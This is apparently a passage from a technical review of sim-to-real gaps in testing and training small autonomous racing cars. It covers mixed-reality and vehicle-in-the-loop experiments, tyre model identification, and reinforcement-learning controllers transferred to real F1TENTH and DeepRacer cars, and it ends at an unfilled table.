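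Research groups use these names differently. *A Mixed-Reality Testbed for Autonomous Vehicles* (Ahmad, Sabouni and colleagues, 2026) describes small robots with car-like steering that see their surroundings through a simulator's cameras and LiDAR. By the definitions above, this is a vehicle-in-the-loop test, since nothing virtual is added to real images. In their review of 235 studies, Lambertenghi and colleagues warn that the labels do not show which parts are real, and instead classify each experiment by six components: the road and weather, other road users, sensing, localisation (working out the vehicle's own position), vehicle motion, and the computer and driving software. Among techniques for reducing the gap, they count 28 studies with vehicle-in-the-loop tests on roads and 21 with mixed reality, but only one in a separate category for vehicle-in-the-loop tests on small-scale vehicles.

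Zhang, Badakis and colleagues (2025), in *A Vehicle-in-the-Loop Simulator with AI-Powered Digital Twins*, built a system that places a real F1TENTH car in a simulated neighbourhood. The car drives in a 7 by 3 m laboratory, which represents a virtual area ten times as long and ten times as wide, with traffic lights, pedestrians and other cars. Because the pedestrians are simulated, nobody is hurt if the real car fails to brake for them. The system does not yet support controllers that drive from camera images. It can therefore test path following and speed control, but not image processing, the part of a learned controller most likely to be affected by a change from simulated to real images.

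### The car, the rooms and the two driving systems

Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco built their vehicle on the DonkeyCar software. It carried a camera and a depth sensor with a range of up to 5 m. Four motion-capture cameras tracked reflective markers on the car 100 times a second. In a test on two markers 240 mm apart, the motion-capture system had an average error of 0.4 mm, far smaller than the error of the camera-based estimates in the 2021 study.

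The researchers tested one end-to-end system and one modular system. The end-to-end system was the DAVE-2 network, which they trained to follow the centre of the lane and move aside for obstacles. Its training data came from 50 laps on the real track, some of which included recoveries from the edge. The dataset had nearly 180,000 images, including mirrored copies.

The modular system contains no learned parts. It groups nearby points in the depth data into obstacles, plans a path around them and follows it. It gets the car's position from the motion-capture cameras, even in the physical tests, so the experiment could not reveal failures in which a car misjudges where it is. Both systems ran on a workstation in every kind of test, which kept the computing delay similar.

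The car drove in two rooms. The first, a laboratory with few background objects, had a 4 by 4 m track with wide white edge lines and a dotted centre line. In the easy scenario, two obstacles stood on straight sections, where the car had time to detect them. In the hard scenario, one stood on a bend and the other just after it, both in the car's expected path. The second room, which was not in the network's training data, was larger and more cluttered, with a different floor colour, narrower edge lines and no centre line.

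In the first room, the researchers ran each system on the physical car at least five times per scenario, and continued until it had succeeded at least four times. They then ran the same number of tests in the other three ways. In the second room, they made three runs of each kind and left out the vehicle-in-the-loop test. The study included more than 311 runs: 126 with the driving systems, 95 tests of vehicle motion and 90 tests of the sensor data.

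### Where the failures appeared

A run counts as a failure if the car hits an obstacle or leaves the road.

| System | Scenario | Simulation | Vehicle-in-the-loop | Mixed reality | Physical |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| End-to-end | Easy | 0/5 | 0/5 | 0/5 | 0/5 |
| End-to-end | Hard | 5/5 | 5/5 | 0/5 | 0/5 |
| End-to-end | New room | 0/3 | Not run | 3/3 | 3/3 |
| Modular | Easy | 0/5 | 0/5 | 0/5 | 0/5 |
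| Modular | Hard | 0/8 | 2/8 | 4/8 | 4/8 |
| Modular | New room | 0/3 | Not run | 0/3 | 0/3 |

In the hard scenario, the end-to-end system left the road in every simulated run but completed every physical run, so the simulated failures were false alarms. The system also failed all five vehicle-in-the-loop runs, which used the real car's motion. The failures disappeared only when the real camera supplied the view of the surroundings, which suggests that the simulated images caused them.

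The network had been trained only on real images, so images of the simulated laboratory differed from its training data. The researchers had covered the simulated floor with photographs of the real one, but the simulated images scored only 0.21 for structural similarity to real ones. This measure compares local patterns of light and dark, and identical images score 1.

The same unfamiliar images did much less harm in the easy scenario. The researchers compared the paths using the Fréchet distance, which is the length of the shortest lead that would let a person walk one path and a dog the other, from start to end, without either turning back. The distance between the simulated and physical paths was 0.53 m in the easy scenario, where the car still got round, and 3.25 m in the hard one. Mixed reality reduced it to about 0.3 m in both.

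In the new room the simulation was wrong in the opposite direction, giving false confidence. The end-to-end system completed all three simulated runs, but the physical car left the road every time, on average after 37% of the track. The researchers suggest that the simulation did not reflect the differences between the two real rooms because its visuals stayed the same. That is plausible, but they ran no vehicle-in-the-loop test in this room, so both the motion and the images changed between simulation and mixed reality. The results from the first room make the images the more likely cause but don't rule out the motion.

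Mixed reality reproduced all three failures in the new room, but this was not a very demanding test. The controller received the real camera's view of the room with only the obstacles added, so if the background caused the failures, mixed reality was almost certain to reproduce them.

The modular system's results in the hard scenario are more informative about mixed reality. The system never failed in simulation, but on the physical car it failed in four of eight runs, colliding twice and leaving the road twice. In the vehicle-in-the-loop tests it collided once and left the road once, but at different places from where it failed on the physical car. In mixed reality it collided twice and left the road twice, and the collisions happened at the same obstacle as on the physical car.

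The researchers write that the mixed-reality failures had the same type and location as the physical ones, but the match looks looser in their completion figures. Averaged over all eight runs, the modular system completed 62% of the track on the physical car and 75% in mixed reality. It failed equally often in both settings, but if successful runs count as 100%, the failed runs ended after about a quarter of the track on the physical car and about half of it in mixed reality.

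### Giving the planner the true obstacle positions

In the modular system, the researchers could separate perception from the rest by bypassing obstacle detection and giving the planner the obstacles' true positions. They repeated the hard scenario this way eight times in simulation and eight times on the physical car.

| Source of the obstacle positions | Failures in simulation | Failures on the physical car |
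|---|---|---|
| The system's own depth sensor | 0/8 | 4/8 |
| True positions | 0/8 | 0/8 |

All the failures disappeared when the planner knew where the obstacles were, so the planner, the steering and the real car's tyres were evidently good enough for this scenario. The researchers conclude that the failures occurred because the system detected obstacles too late, and that clean simulated depth data had hidden this perception problem.

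The result is good evidence that the failures depended on perception. However, a planner given true positions can also prepare for an obstacle still out of view round a bend, which even a flawless sensor could not detect. The paper does not mention hiding obstacles from the planner until the car could have seen them, so some of the improvement may come from advance notice.

In the mixed-reality runs, the simulator supplied the distances to the obstacles, and the real sensor supplied the distances to everything else. If the mixed-reality failures had the same cause as the physical ones, that cause cannot have been how the real sensor measured the surfaces of real obstacles. Noise in the rest of the depth data would be a better explanation. Settling this would require comparing when the system detected each obstacle in each run, but the published results do not include those times.

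With true positions instead of the depth sensor, the Fréchet distance between the simulated and physical paths fell from 1.37 m to 0.25 m. The researchers take this as a sign that the simulated motion was accurate when perception was not a factor. Part of the drop is more simply explained by early stops. Half of the physical runs with the depth sensor ended early, and a path that stops at an obstacle is bound to be far from one that goes all the way round.

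The same choice arises in tests of full-size vehicles. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (2026) describes tests in which a converted Lincoln MKZ drove among virtual traffic at the Mcity test track, and its driving software received the true states of the other vehicles directly. The facility can also insert the virtual vehicles into the car's camera images, which tests the whole system. The small car's system would have passed a test with true positions, but it failed half of its physical runs.

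### Differences in motion

Measuring a gap between simulation and reality does not show that the gap matters. Lambertenghi and colleagues describe a chain in which a flaw in the simulator may change how the system drives, which may change whether it passes the test. Each step needs its own evidence. They point out that better images do not always change how the system drives, and that a small timing error can change the result when a car barely brakes in time.

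Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco measured the actuation gap by sending identical commands to the real and simulated cars. Driving straight ahead for three seconds, the real car covered 2.87 m and the simulated one 30% more. (The paper also lists the simulated car's average speed as 70% too low, which is hard to reconcile with the longer distance.)

The steering results were worse. The real car's turning radius, averaged over three steering settings in each direction, was 1.79 m to the left and 1.14 m to the right. The simulated car's radius was 0.98 m in both directions, which was too small by 0.81 m (45%) to the left and 0.16 m (14%) to the right. The researchers suspect that whoever calibrated the simulator did so on right turns. A calibration test in only one direction would not have revealed the real car's asymmetry.

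Yet these large errors changed few results, if any. The end-to-end system had the same failure counts in simulation and with the real car's motion. When the modular system had the true obstacle positions, it passed every run in both simulation and reality. Only the modular system's two vehicle-in-the-loop failures, which did not occur in full simulation, suggest that motion mattered.

Feedback probably explains this. In the steering test, the car carried out a fixed series of commands without correcting its errors. In normal driving, a controller that has turned too sharply can use feedback to steer back in the next cycle. When the simulated car followed a set of target points, with correction, its path was between 7 and 13 cm from the real one on most courses. The error was still 38 cm on sharp turns, where the controller has less time to correct. An error that large could put a car off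 the road on a narrow track.

With vehicle-in-the-loop testing, the errors in turning radius fell to zero. This mainly confirms that the tracking works, because the virtual car copies the position of a real one. The braking error, however, grew. The real car stopped in 18 cm, while the braking distance was about 2 cm too short in simulation and about 5 cm too long in vehicle-in-the-loop testing. Using a real car therefore does not guarantee a smaller error in every measurement.

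### Differences in sensor data

The mixed-reality images were much closer to real ones than the simulated images were. Structural similarity to the real images rose from 0.21 to 0.93 in scenes with obstacles, and from 0.23 to 0.81 in a test with virtual lane markings. The average error in the depth data fell from 11 cm to 4 cm. Much of the improvement is automatic, because most of a mixed-reality image is the real image.

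In a more demanding check, the researchers tested whether virtual obstacles appear in the right place. They put real obstacles in front of the car, inserted virtual ones at the same positions, and compared the outlines. The score is the area the two outlines share divided by the total area they cover, so a perfect match scores 1. A single obstacle straight ahead scored between 0.68 and 0.90 at distances from 40 to 160 cm. Two obstacles, one on each side, scored 0.75 at 40 cm but only 0.29 at 160 cm. A controller that has to pass between distant obstacles would therefore receive images of a noticeably different gap in mixed reality than in the real world, even though the background is real.

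These image scores do not predict failures on their own. The simulator rendered the easy and hard scenarios in the same way, but the end-to-end system passed every simulated run in one and failed every run in the other. The scores also do not show whether the simulator makes the task harder or easier. Unrealistic images made driving harder for the end-to-end network in the familiar room, while unrealistically clean depth data made it easier for the modular system.

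To connect a flaw in the simulation to a changed test result, researchers would need to introduce errors of known size and find out when the result changes. For example, they could add increasing noise to the simulated depth data until the modular system began to hit obstacles, then check whether the real sensor was noisier than that. Lambertenghi and colleagues recommend experiments of this general kind. They could not tell from their data how many of the 235 studies had traced a flaw to a changed test result.

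### What R-CARLA's percentages measure

Another approach is to improve the simulator and measure how much closer it gets to reality. CARLA is an open-source simulator of city driving with detailed cameras and LiDAR, but its vehicle physics does not work for 1:10 cars. In *R-CARLA*, Brunner, Ghignone and colleagues (2025) kept CARLA's sensors, replaced its physics with a model that includes tyre forces, and added a way to build a digital twin of a track from LiDAR recordings. They report that the new motion model reduced the sim-to-real gap by 42% and the sensor simulation reduced it by 81% (82% in the abstract).

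The 42% reduction was measured on a half-size gokart and does not cover small cars. The researchers could not calculate a reduction for the F1TENTH car because the original CARLA physics could not simulate it at all. The difference between the gokart's simulated and real lap times fell from 5.48 to 1.03 seconds, a reduction of 81%. The error in its maximum distance from the planned path fell by 34%, and the error in its average distance by 11%. The 42% is the average of these three percentages, and most of it comes from lap time. The maximum distance is more relevant to a safety test, since a car leaves the track where it strays furthest from the path.

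The 81% for sensors comes from a different comparison. Brunner and colleagues ran their simulator once with the car's true position given to the planner and controller, and once with the position estimated from simulated sensor data, as on the real car. The table shows the difference in seconds between the simulated and real lap times for each run.

| Vehicle and track | True position given | Position estimated from simulated sensors |
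|---|---|---|
| F1TENTH, gokart track | 0.21 | 0.064 |
| F1TENTH, airfield track | 0.28 | 0.02 |
| F1TENTH, cellar track | 0.172 | 0.021 |
| Gokart, gokart track | 0.459 | 1.03 |

The 81% figure is an average over the three F1TENTH rows. It shows that a simulator that includes localisation errors predicts the small car's lap time better than one that leaves them out. This agrees with the obstacle experiment, where perfect information also made the simulated results too optimistic. The figure does not show that R-CARLA's sensors are 81% closer to reality than another simulator's.

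The average leaves out the gokart, whose lap-time error more than doubled when the simulated sensors were introduced. The error in the F1TENTH car's maximum distance from the path also grew on two of the three tracks, although it was small on both, at 11 cm or less.

Brunner and colleagues compared how well a hand-designed controller completed its laps, so none of these figures concerns failures or learned controllers. A simulator that predicts normal lap times to within a few hundredths of a second is useful for tuning a racing car, but testing whether it also predicts a crash after a late detection would require runs in which the car crashed.

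### Fitting the simulator to a particular car

Even a good vehicle model needs the right numbers for a particular car and floor. Engineers call the process of finding them system identification. For fast driving, the most important numbers describe the tyres. A cornering tyre does not roll exactly where it points, and the angle between the two directions is the slip angle, *α*. The usual formula for the sideways force *F*, from the engineer Hans Pacejka, is

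*F* = *D* sin(*C* arctan(*Bα* − *E*(*Bα* − arctan(*Bα*))))

The four constants set the height and shape of the curve. The force rises with the slip angle, then levels off as the tyre reaches the limit of its grip. The front and rear tyres have separate constants, so there are eight numbers to find.

The traditional method is to drive at a constant speed while slowly increasing the steering. The car is then almost in a steady turn, so its mass, speed and rate of turning determine the tyre forces. This works well but needs open space with the same surface as the track. Dikici, Ghignone and colleagues (2024), in *Learning-Based On-Track System Identification for Scaled Autonomous Racing in Under a Minute*, found a way to do it from 30 seconds of ordinary laps:

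1. Start with a rough tyre model and use it to predict the car's sideways speed and rate of turning one time step ahead.
2. Train a very small neural network, with 58 adjustable numbers, to predict the model's errors.
3. Use the model and network together to simulate a slow, steady increase in steering, which the real car never had room to perform.
4. Fit the tyre formula to this simulated turn, and repeat from the start with the improved model.

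Six rounds take about three seconds on the car's own computer. The researchers compared the resulting tyre model with those produced by the traditional method and by nonlinear least squares, which adjusts the eight numbers directly until the predictions fit the recorded laps as closely as possible. They then ran the same racing controller with each tyre model on an F1TENTH car.

| | New method | Steady turning | Least squares |
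|---|---|---|---|
| Error in sideways speed (m/s) | 0.0233 | 0.0239 | 0.0289 |
| Error in rate of turning (rad/s) | 0.106 | 0.108 | 0.0655 |
| Lap time (s) | 8.10 | 8.16 | No valid lap |
| Average distance from planned path (m) | 0.082 | 0.092 | No valid lap |

Least squares predicted the rate of turning far more accurately than the other methods, but its tyre model made the car undrivable, so choosing the simulator with the smallest error in turning rate would have been a mistake. The model underestimated the tyre forces, which meant the controller relied on too low an estimate of the car's grip. Predicting one step ahead hardly tests for this problem, because a wrong force has little time to move the car. Dikici and colleagues acknowledge that their error measure is not a fully reliable guide to the quality of a tyre model.

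The slow laboratory tests, in which large errors in motion rarely mattered, support only limited conclusions because the cars drove at less than about 1 metre a second, well within their grip. A racing controller that uses a tyre model to calculate its steering near the limit of grip depends much more on that model. When Dikici and colleagues put soft tyres on the car but kept the model for hard ones, the car still completed its laps. After 30 seconds of new data and one second of training, its lap time fell from 8.75 to 8.5 seconds and its average distance from the path fell from 16 to 11 cm.

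The fast method has not replaced the traditional one. *MAP2* (2026) still used steady turning to find the tyre constants of a 1:10 car. *Vision-Augmented On-Track System Identification for Autonomous Racing via Attention-Based Priors* (2026) instead combines on-track fitting with visual information, because the usual fitting programs can produce large errors if they start from a poor guess.

The motor needs its own model, which Dikici and colleagues did not identify. Zhang and colleagues trained a network on 92,077 samples from F1TENTH cars to predict speed from recent commands and speeds, and compared it with a simple geometric model. Both models followed almost the same path as the real car, but the network predicted its speed better. A path-following controller steers back to the same line at almost any moderate speed, so a matching path is poor evidence that the simulated motor is accurate.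 Errors in speed would matter in a test of whether the car can stop in time.

The right motor model also depends on how the controller commands the motor. *On learning racing policies with reinforcement learning* (2025) describes two ways on a 1:8 car. The controller can request a wheel speed and let a fast control loop in the motor electronics reach it, or it can set the motor current directly, which is closer to how a person uses the throttle. The fast loop compensates for some of the motor's behaviour, so a simulator fitted to a car using speed requests may be wrong for the same car using current control.

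Delays need the same care. In *Towards Sim2Real Transfer of Autonomy Algorithms using AutoDRIVE Ecosystem*, Samak, Samak and Krovi (2023) matched the response delays and limits of their simulated motors to those of a 1:14 car. They report that a parking program tested in simulation then worked flawlessly on the real car. But the car's top speed was only about 0.26 metres a second. At that speed, a delay of a tenth of a second moves the car less than 3 cm, so a successful parking test is weak evidence that the simulated delays were accurate enough for racing.

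## Controllers trained in simulation and driven on the car

An error in a simulator does more harm when a controller learns to drive in the simulator than when researchers only test it there. In a test, the controller encounters the error only if its driving happens to trigger it. During training, a controller tries so many actions that it is likely to find some that earn reward only because the simulator is wrong, and it learns to rely on them. Charles and colleagues describe this as overfitting to the simulator.

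### From a reward to a driver

In *Accelerating Real-World Overtaking in F1TENTH Racing Employing Reinforcement Learning Methods*, Steiner, van der Spuy and colleagues (2025) trained an F1TENTH car to overtake. Their network receives the car's speed, its steering angle and ten distances averaged from the LiDAR scan, and outputs a steering angle and a speed of up to 2 metres a second. Each training episode starts at a random point on one of 24 simulated tracks, with four slower cars ahead. It ends when the car hits something, stops making progress or reaches 3,000 steps.

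The training algorithm, TD3, trains an actor, which is the network that drives, alongside critics, which estimate future reward as DeepRacer's second network does. At each step the reward is

*p*(1 − 0.7*o* − 0.3*s*) − *c*

- *p* is the progress along the centre line since the last step
- *o* rises from 0 to 1 as the nearest wall or car gets closer
- *s* rises from 0 to 1 as the steering changes faster
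- *c* is 25 if the car has just crashed, and otherwise 0

The obstacle term is *o* = 1 − 1/(1 + e^(−35(*d* − 0.5))), where *d* is the distance to the nearest obstacle in metres. At 60 cm, *o* is 0.03 and hardly matters. At 40 cm it is 0.97, and the car keeps only about a third of its progress reward. The steering term is meant to switch on in the same way at about 0.3 radians a second. (As printed, its formula penalises slow changes instead, but the text describes the opposite.)

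The team chose these thresholds after watching agents trained without the penalties. Faster steering changes had made the driving unstable, especially on the real car. The final network never trained on the car, but the team used what it learned from physical runs to design the reward.

An earlier version of the reward included a bonus for each overtake. Agents trained with it drove poorly when no car was directly ahead, so the team removed it. Researchers call this reward hacking, where an agent scores well by the formula without doing what its designers wanted. The choice of reward can matter a great deal even without such a bonus. In *Unifying F1TENTH Autonomous Racing*, Evans, Trumpp and colleagues (2024) trained otherwise identical simulated agents with three different rewards. Agents rewarded for progress along the track ended up covering about half a lap on average, while those rewarded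 for choosing the same actions as a classical controller covered about 90%.

Exploiting the simulator is a different problem, because it can happen even when the reward is well chosen. Chisari, Liniger and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from Simulation, Racing in Reality*, knew of one error that their controller might exploit. A real tyre that is using much of its grip to accelerate has less left for cornering, but their simulator left this out. A controller could therefore have learned to accelerate hard in the middle of a bend, with grip that the real car would not have. To discourage this, they gave a reward of −0.01 instead of the usual progress reward whenever the rear tyre's forces broke the limit

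*F*ᵧ² + (0.9*F*ₓ)² ≤ (0.95*D*)²

where *F*ᵧ is the sideways force, *F*ₓ is the force along the car and *D* is the greatest sideways force the tyre can produce. The car got the same −0.01 for coming too close to the edge of the track. This keeps the controller away from conditions in which the simulator is known to be wrong, though it may also give up some usable grip. It cannot help with errors that nobody has noticed.

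Mammadov (2023), in *End-to-End Lidar-Driven Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Racing*, saw signs of such an error in an F1TENTH agent whose obstacle avoidance sometimes relied too much on the simulated car's motion. Evans and colleagues mention the same problem outside reinforcement learning, in methods that use simulated evolution to improve a racing line and its controller together.

### The physical trials

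The early trials used several training algorithms. Balaji and colleagues trained DeepRacer with PPO, which limits how much each update can change the network. Chisari and colleagues used soft actor-critic (SAC), which also rewards the network for varying its actions so that it keeps exploring. *Latent Imagination Facilitates Zero-Shot Transfer in Autonomous Racing* (Brunnbauer, Berducci and colleagues, 2021) used Dreamer, which first trains a world model, a network that predicts what will happen after each action. Dreamer then trains the controller on sequences the world model generates, so it needs less time in the simulator.

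| Trial | Car | Training in simulation | Physical track | Speed on the car | Physical runs | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balaji and colleagues | DeepRacer, camera | PPO | Printed copy of a simulated track; 12 m tape track | 0.5 to 1.6 m/s | 30 for each of 17 training set-ups | Between 3 and 26 of the 30 |
| Chisari and colleagues | 1:43 car, overhead cameras | SAC, 50 hours of simulated driving | 18 m, 13 turns, walls | Peaks above 3 m/s | Average results per lap, no number of laps | Collisions not counted |
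| Brunnbauer and colleagues | F1TENTH, LiDAR | Dreamer, 2 million steps | 52 m, 0.89 m wide at the narrowest point | Not stated | Three laps described | None described |
| Mammadov | F1TENTH, LiDAR | PPO, 12 to 15 hours, about 500 tracks | Sharp turns, obstacles, changing width | Not stated | Not stated | "Usually" crashed at ambiguous places |
| Steiner and colleagues | F1TENTH, LiDAR | TD3, 140,000 steps | Up to 9 by 4.5 m, 2 m wide | Up to 1.5 m/s | One-lap overtaking attempts against three kinds of opponent | 13% |

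Only Balaji and colleagues give enough detail to work out a failure rate for each controller and condition. Mammadov writes that the agent adapted to the real car without any adjustment but usually crashed where the LiDAR scan did not show which way the track went. Both statements can be true, but Mammadov does not report the number of laps, so readers cannot tell how often the car completed one.

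Brunnbauer and colleagues describe one lap forwards, one in the reverse direction and one with two obstacles after the hardest turn. The Dreamer agent completed all three, although it had not trained on this track. This is good evidence that the transfer is possible, but three laps are too few to estimate how often it would fail. The paper describes no run on the car with a "model-free" method, meaning one without a world model, yet it presents Dreamer as succeeding in the real world where such methods fail. Those failures happened in simulation, on the two harder of the three training tracks. The other teams in the table drove real cars with PPO, SAC and TD3, which are all model-free.

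### Changes made before the reported run

Before a zero-shot trial, researchers often adjust parts of the system other than the network. The real car's speed changed with its battery level, so Balaji and colleagues set the throttle by hand to keep most laps between 18 and 22 seconds. Brunnbauer and colleagues filtered the steering commands to protect the servo. These adjustments are reasonable, but the result depends on them as well as on the network, so someone who copies only the network may not get the same driving.

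Lowering the speed makes a larger difference. Steiner and colleagues reduced their car's top speed from 2 metres a second in simulation to 1.5 on the real track because network delays made the steering respond late. They also slowed the opponent to 0.75 metres a second, after training and testing in simulation against opponents driving at up to 1.5. The success rate was 88% in simulation and 87% on the real track, and the team concludes that it had largely overcome the sim-to-real gap. But overtaking was easier on the real track, because the learned car could drive twice as fast as its opponent, compared with a third faster than the fastest opponents in simulation. This may have made up for worse driving.

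The team's comparison of two learned controllers is more convincing, because both drove under the same conditions. The agent trained without other cars overtook in 55% of simulated attempts and 56% of physical ones. In both settings, its rate was about 30 percentage points lower than that of the agent trained with opponents, so the benefit of training with opponents carried over to the car.

Failed transfers are harder to find in published work than successful ones. Stellenbosch University reports that a controller by its master's student Devin Jefferies performed almost identically in simulation and on a real car. Siegert, Ghignone and Magno (2026) report a failure in *Continual-RL for Generalization in Autonomous Racing on the RoboRacer Platform*. They fitted their simulator's tyre model to real data, using the 30-second method of Dikici and colleagues, and copied the real track layouts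 into the simulator, but none of the controllers they trained in it worked on the car. They mention this in half a sentence, in a paper about training on the car instead, and do not say how the controllers failed. A team without such an alternative to report might never publish the failure, so the success rate in published papers is probably higher than in laboratories.

### When the best controller in simulation does worse on the car

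Chisari and colleagues report a well-documented ranking reversal. They compared three versions of SAC with model predictive control (MPC). MPC is a classical method that repeatedly uses a model of the car to plan the best commands for the next fraction of a second, carrying out only the first command of each plan. Two of the SAC versions included a penalty meant to produce better-behaved networks. The table gives averages per lap in seconds. "Near the wall" means the time the car spent beyond a safety margin.

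| Controller | Lap time in simulation | Lap time on the car | Near the wall in simulation | Near the wall on the car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain SAC | 10.0 | 13.53 | 0.036 | 2.15 |
| SAC, penalty on network weights | 9.8 | 13.18 | 0.090 | 1.79 |
| SAC, penalty on commands | 9.8 | 11.43 | 0.017 | 1.07 |
| MPC | 8.7 | 10.57 | 0.086 | 1.53 |

In simulation, plain SAC spent less than half as long near the wall as MPC, but on the car it spent 40% longer there than MPC. The safety ranking of plain SAC and the version with a penalty on its weights also reversed. Choosing the safer controller from the simulation results would therefore have been wrong in both comparisons. Lap times were more reliable, since no two controllers switched order between simulation and the car.

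The simulator was even less useful for predicting time near the wall, which was 18 to 63 times as high on the car as in simulation, although the simulator added random errors to the car's motion. Plain SAC gave the most jittery commands of the four, and Chisari and colleagues point out that rapid commands shift the car's weight between its wheels, which their simulator does not model. That would explain why plain SAC lost more than MPC did. MPC may also have benefited from the team's hand tuning. The results come from one network of each kind, so another training run might have changed the order.

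Balaji and colleagues report a larger but less clear-cut reversal. They trained four DeepRacer networks on the same simulated track with different top speeds, then tested each one 30 times on real tracks at 0.5 to 1 metre a second.

| Top speed in training (m/s) | Progress round the simulated track | Successful physical trials |
|---|---|---|
| 0.33 | 100% | 4 of 30 |
| 1 | 100% | 12 of 30 |
| 1.67 | 91.1% | 23 of 30 |
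| 2.33 | 57.9% | 24 of 30 |

Choosing a network by its progress in simulation would have ruled out the best one and kept the worst. However, the networks were simulated at different speeds, so the fastest network had the hardest test. On the real tracks, the slowest network had to drive up to three times as fast as it had in training, with no direct measure of its speed. Testing all four networks in simulation at the real car's speed might have ranked them correctly. The reversal is therefore as much evidence about the choice of simulated test as about the simulator.

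### Varying the simulator during training

Domain randomisation addresses differences that researchers know about but cannot model exactly. Chisari and colleagues applied it to the car's motion. If *f* is the change in a velocity that the simulator predicts, the simulated car received

*f*(1 + *ε*)

with a new random *ε* at every step. For forward speed, *ε* lay between −1.5 and 1.5, so the simulated car sometimes slowed down when it should have sped up. The ranges for sideways speed and rate of turning were wider still.

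Without this randomisation, the real car could not complete a single lap. The team chose ranges that covered about 80% of the simulator's errors in recorded driving, because ranges that covered all of them produced controllers that drove too conservatively. The recordings came from the real car driven by MPC, so a laboratory can choose ranges this way only if it already has some other way to drive the car.

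Balaji and colleagues addressed the perception gap by varying the camera images. Random changes to hue, saturation, brightness and contrast raised the number of successful trials to 26 of 30, from 12 or 13 for comparable networks without them. Adding shifted images, shadows, sharpening and speckles to the colour changes lowered the total to 18. Random errors in the steering and throttle did not help on their own, but they did when the car also reversed its direction of travel in each episode.

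Combining the most successful settings produced a network that completed 27 of 30 trials and drove laps at 1.6 metres a second. The team had picked those settings from trials on the same tracks under the same conditions, so the network would probably do somewhat worse in a new room.

Mammadov trained an agent with random delays and noise in the sensor readings, but on the real car it sometimes steered from side to side, which it had not done in simulation. Mammadov attributes this to real noise having a different distribution from the simulated noise. Randomisation prepares a controller for the kinds of variation included in the simulator, and real noise can differ from these in its pattern as well as its size.

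### Smoother commands

A simulated steering servo can often change direction faster than a real one without wearing out. If the reward counts only progress, the controller has no reason to avoid this. Brunnbauer and colleagues found that Dreamer tended to switch between extreme steering angles and took unnecessarily curvy paths. They tried subtracting two penalties from the quantity that training maximises:

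*μ*₁|*a*ₜ|² + *μ*₂|*a*ₜ − *a*ₜ₋₁|²

Here *a*ₜ is the command at step *t*. The first term discourages large commands, and the second discourages sudden changes. The steering became smoother, but the agent did not drive better in simulation. Filtering the commands on the car is simpler and needs no new training, but it adds its own delay because a filter responds gradually.

Chisari and colleagues' network outputs how fast to change the steering and motor power rather than their values, so penalizing large outputs discourages jerky driving but allows a steady turn. They first put the penalty in the reward, but the controller learned slowly and performed badly, apparently because a low reward could mean either a poor position on the track or too large a command. Adding the penalty directly to the actor network's update avoided this problem.

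Compared with plain SAC, the penalty shortened the lap by 2.1 seconds on the real car but by only 0.2 seconds in simulation. It also halved the real car's time near the wall. A team that judged the method by simulated lap times would probably have thought it hardly worth tuning the extra settings.

### Learning on the real car

Training on the car itself removes the sim-to-real gap, because the controller learns with the tyres, delays and sensors it will use. However, data collection is slow, since a laboratory with one car can run only one trial at a time. Mistakes early in training can also damage the car.

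Training on the car is easier when the controller can already drive. Chisari and colleagues gave their best simulation-trained network three more hours of training on the car, changing the battery about every 12 minutes. Its driving got worse at first, then recovered. Average lap time fell from 11.43 to 11.01 seconds, and time near the wall fell from 1.07 to 0.44 seconds. Model predictive control (MPC) was still 4% faster but spent more than three times as long near the wall.

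Hildisch, Ghignone and colleagues (2025), in *Drive Fast, Learn Faster*, started from a classical controller instead and trained a network to correct it. The command that reaches the car is a simple sum:

command = classical controller's command + learned correction

The network's correction can change the steering by up to 0.15 radians either way, while the classical controller can use up to 0.42. The correction can add up to 2 metres a second to the speed but subtract only 0.5. Because of these limits, the car drives close to competently even with an untrained network. If the car leaves the track or turns too far from its planned direction, the classical controller takes over until it is back on course.

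After 20 minutes of training on the car's processor, the corrected controller lapped up to 11.5% faster than the best classical one, at speeds over 6.5 metres a second. A network without an underlying classical controller needed three times as much training and was still slower, although it also beat the earlier best. The correction needs a working classical controller, a map and a reliable estimate of the car's position, so any fault in these that it cannot learn to correct still affects the driving.

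The speed is a large improvement over earlier training of this kind. Hildisch and colleagues describe one project in which an F1TENTH car took three hours to learn an oval at about 2 metres a second. In another, training took only ten minutes, but the car had the same speed limit and had to stop every 20 steps to update the network. A third, FastRLAP, learned from camera images in 20 minutes and reached 4.5 metres a second, but needed an external computer.

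Siegert and colleagues extended the work of Hildisch and colleagues to new tracks. They dropped the classical controller, partly because the system for switching back to it could fail to detect when the car was sliding out of a bend while still pointing along the track. Instead, a person held down a button while the car drove and released it to prevent a crash. Releasing the button also reduced the network's reward. The network first trained on four real tracks, for 40 to 60 minutes in total, and then had 15 minutes on a fifth, whose polished concrete floor had 30% to 39% less friction than the others.

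A network trained for a long time can lose some of its ability to learn, as more of its units stop responding to any input. To prevent this, the team used continual backpropagation, which resets units that contribute little. They also kept 5,000 varied samples from the earlier tracks, because the car had gone back to driving like a beginner when it started the new track with no stored samples.

They tested these ideas in simulation first, and left one method out of the trials on the real car because it had done worse in simulation. This saved time, but it meant they could not check whether the method would also have done worse on the car. It may not have, because learning seems to have gone differently in the two settings. About 60% of the units in the network trained with continual backpropagation were inactive in simulation, but only 18% were inactive on the car.

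### Learned and classical controllers compared

On real cars, controllers trained in simulation have generally been slower than the best classical ones. Hildisch and colleagues report this of earlier work, and the results of the other trials are mostly consistent with it. Chisari and colleagues' best simulation-trained network was 8% slower than MPC. In time trials without opponents, Steiner and colleagues' agents were slower on average than Follow the Gap, a simple method that steers towards the widest opening in the LiDAR scan. Even in simulation, where no transfer is involved, an end-to-end agent in Evans and colleagues' 2024 benchmark was between 19% and 29% slower than a controller following an optimised racing line. That comparison somewhat favoured the classical controller, which was given the car's true position.

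Part of the difference depends on the information the network receives. An end-to-end network has no information beyond the range of its LiDAR, while a classical planner has a map. *Comparing deep reinforcement learning architectures for autonomous racing* (Evans, Jordaan and Engelbrecht, 2023) tested end-to-end networks against designs closer to a planner. According to the 2024 survey, networks that also received points along the upcoming track learned more steadily from less data and raced better. But such a network needs the car's position, which restricts it to mapped tracks and exposes it to localisation errors.

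Networks trained on the car have now outperformed strong classical controllers. Siegert and colleagues compared their networks on the fifth track with MPC and with MAP, a leading RoboRacer controller that uses a tyre model to follow a racing line. They trained each kind of network three times.

| Controller | Fastest lap (s) | Average lap (s) | Slowest lap (s) | Standard deviation (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
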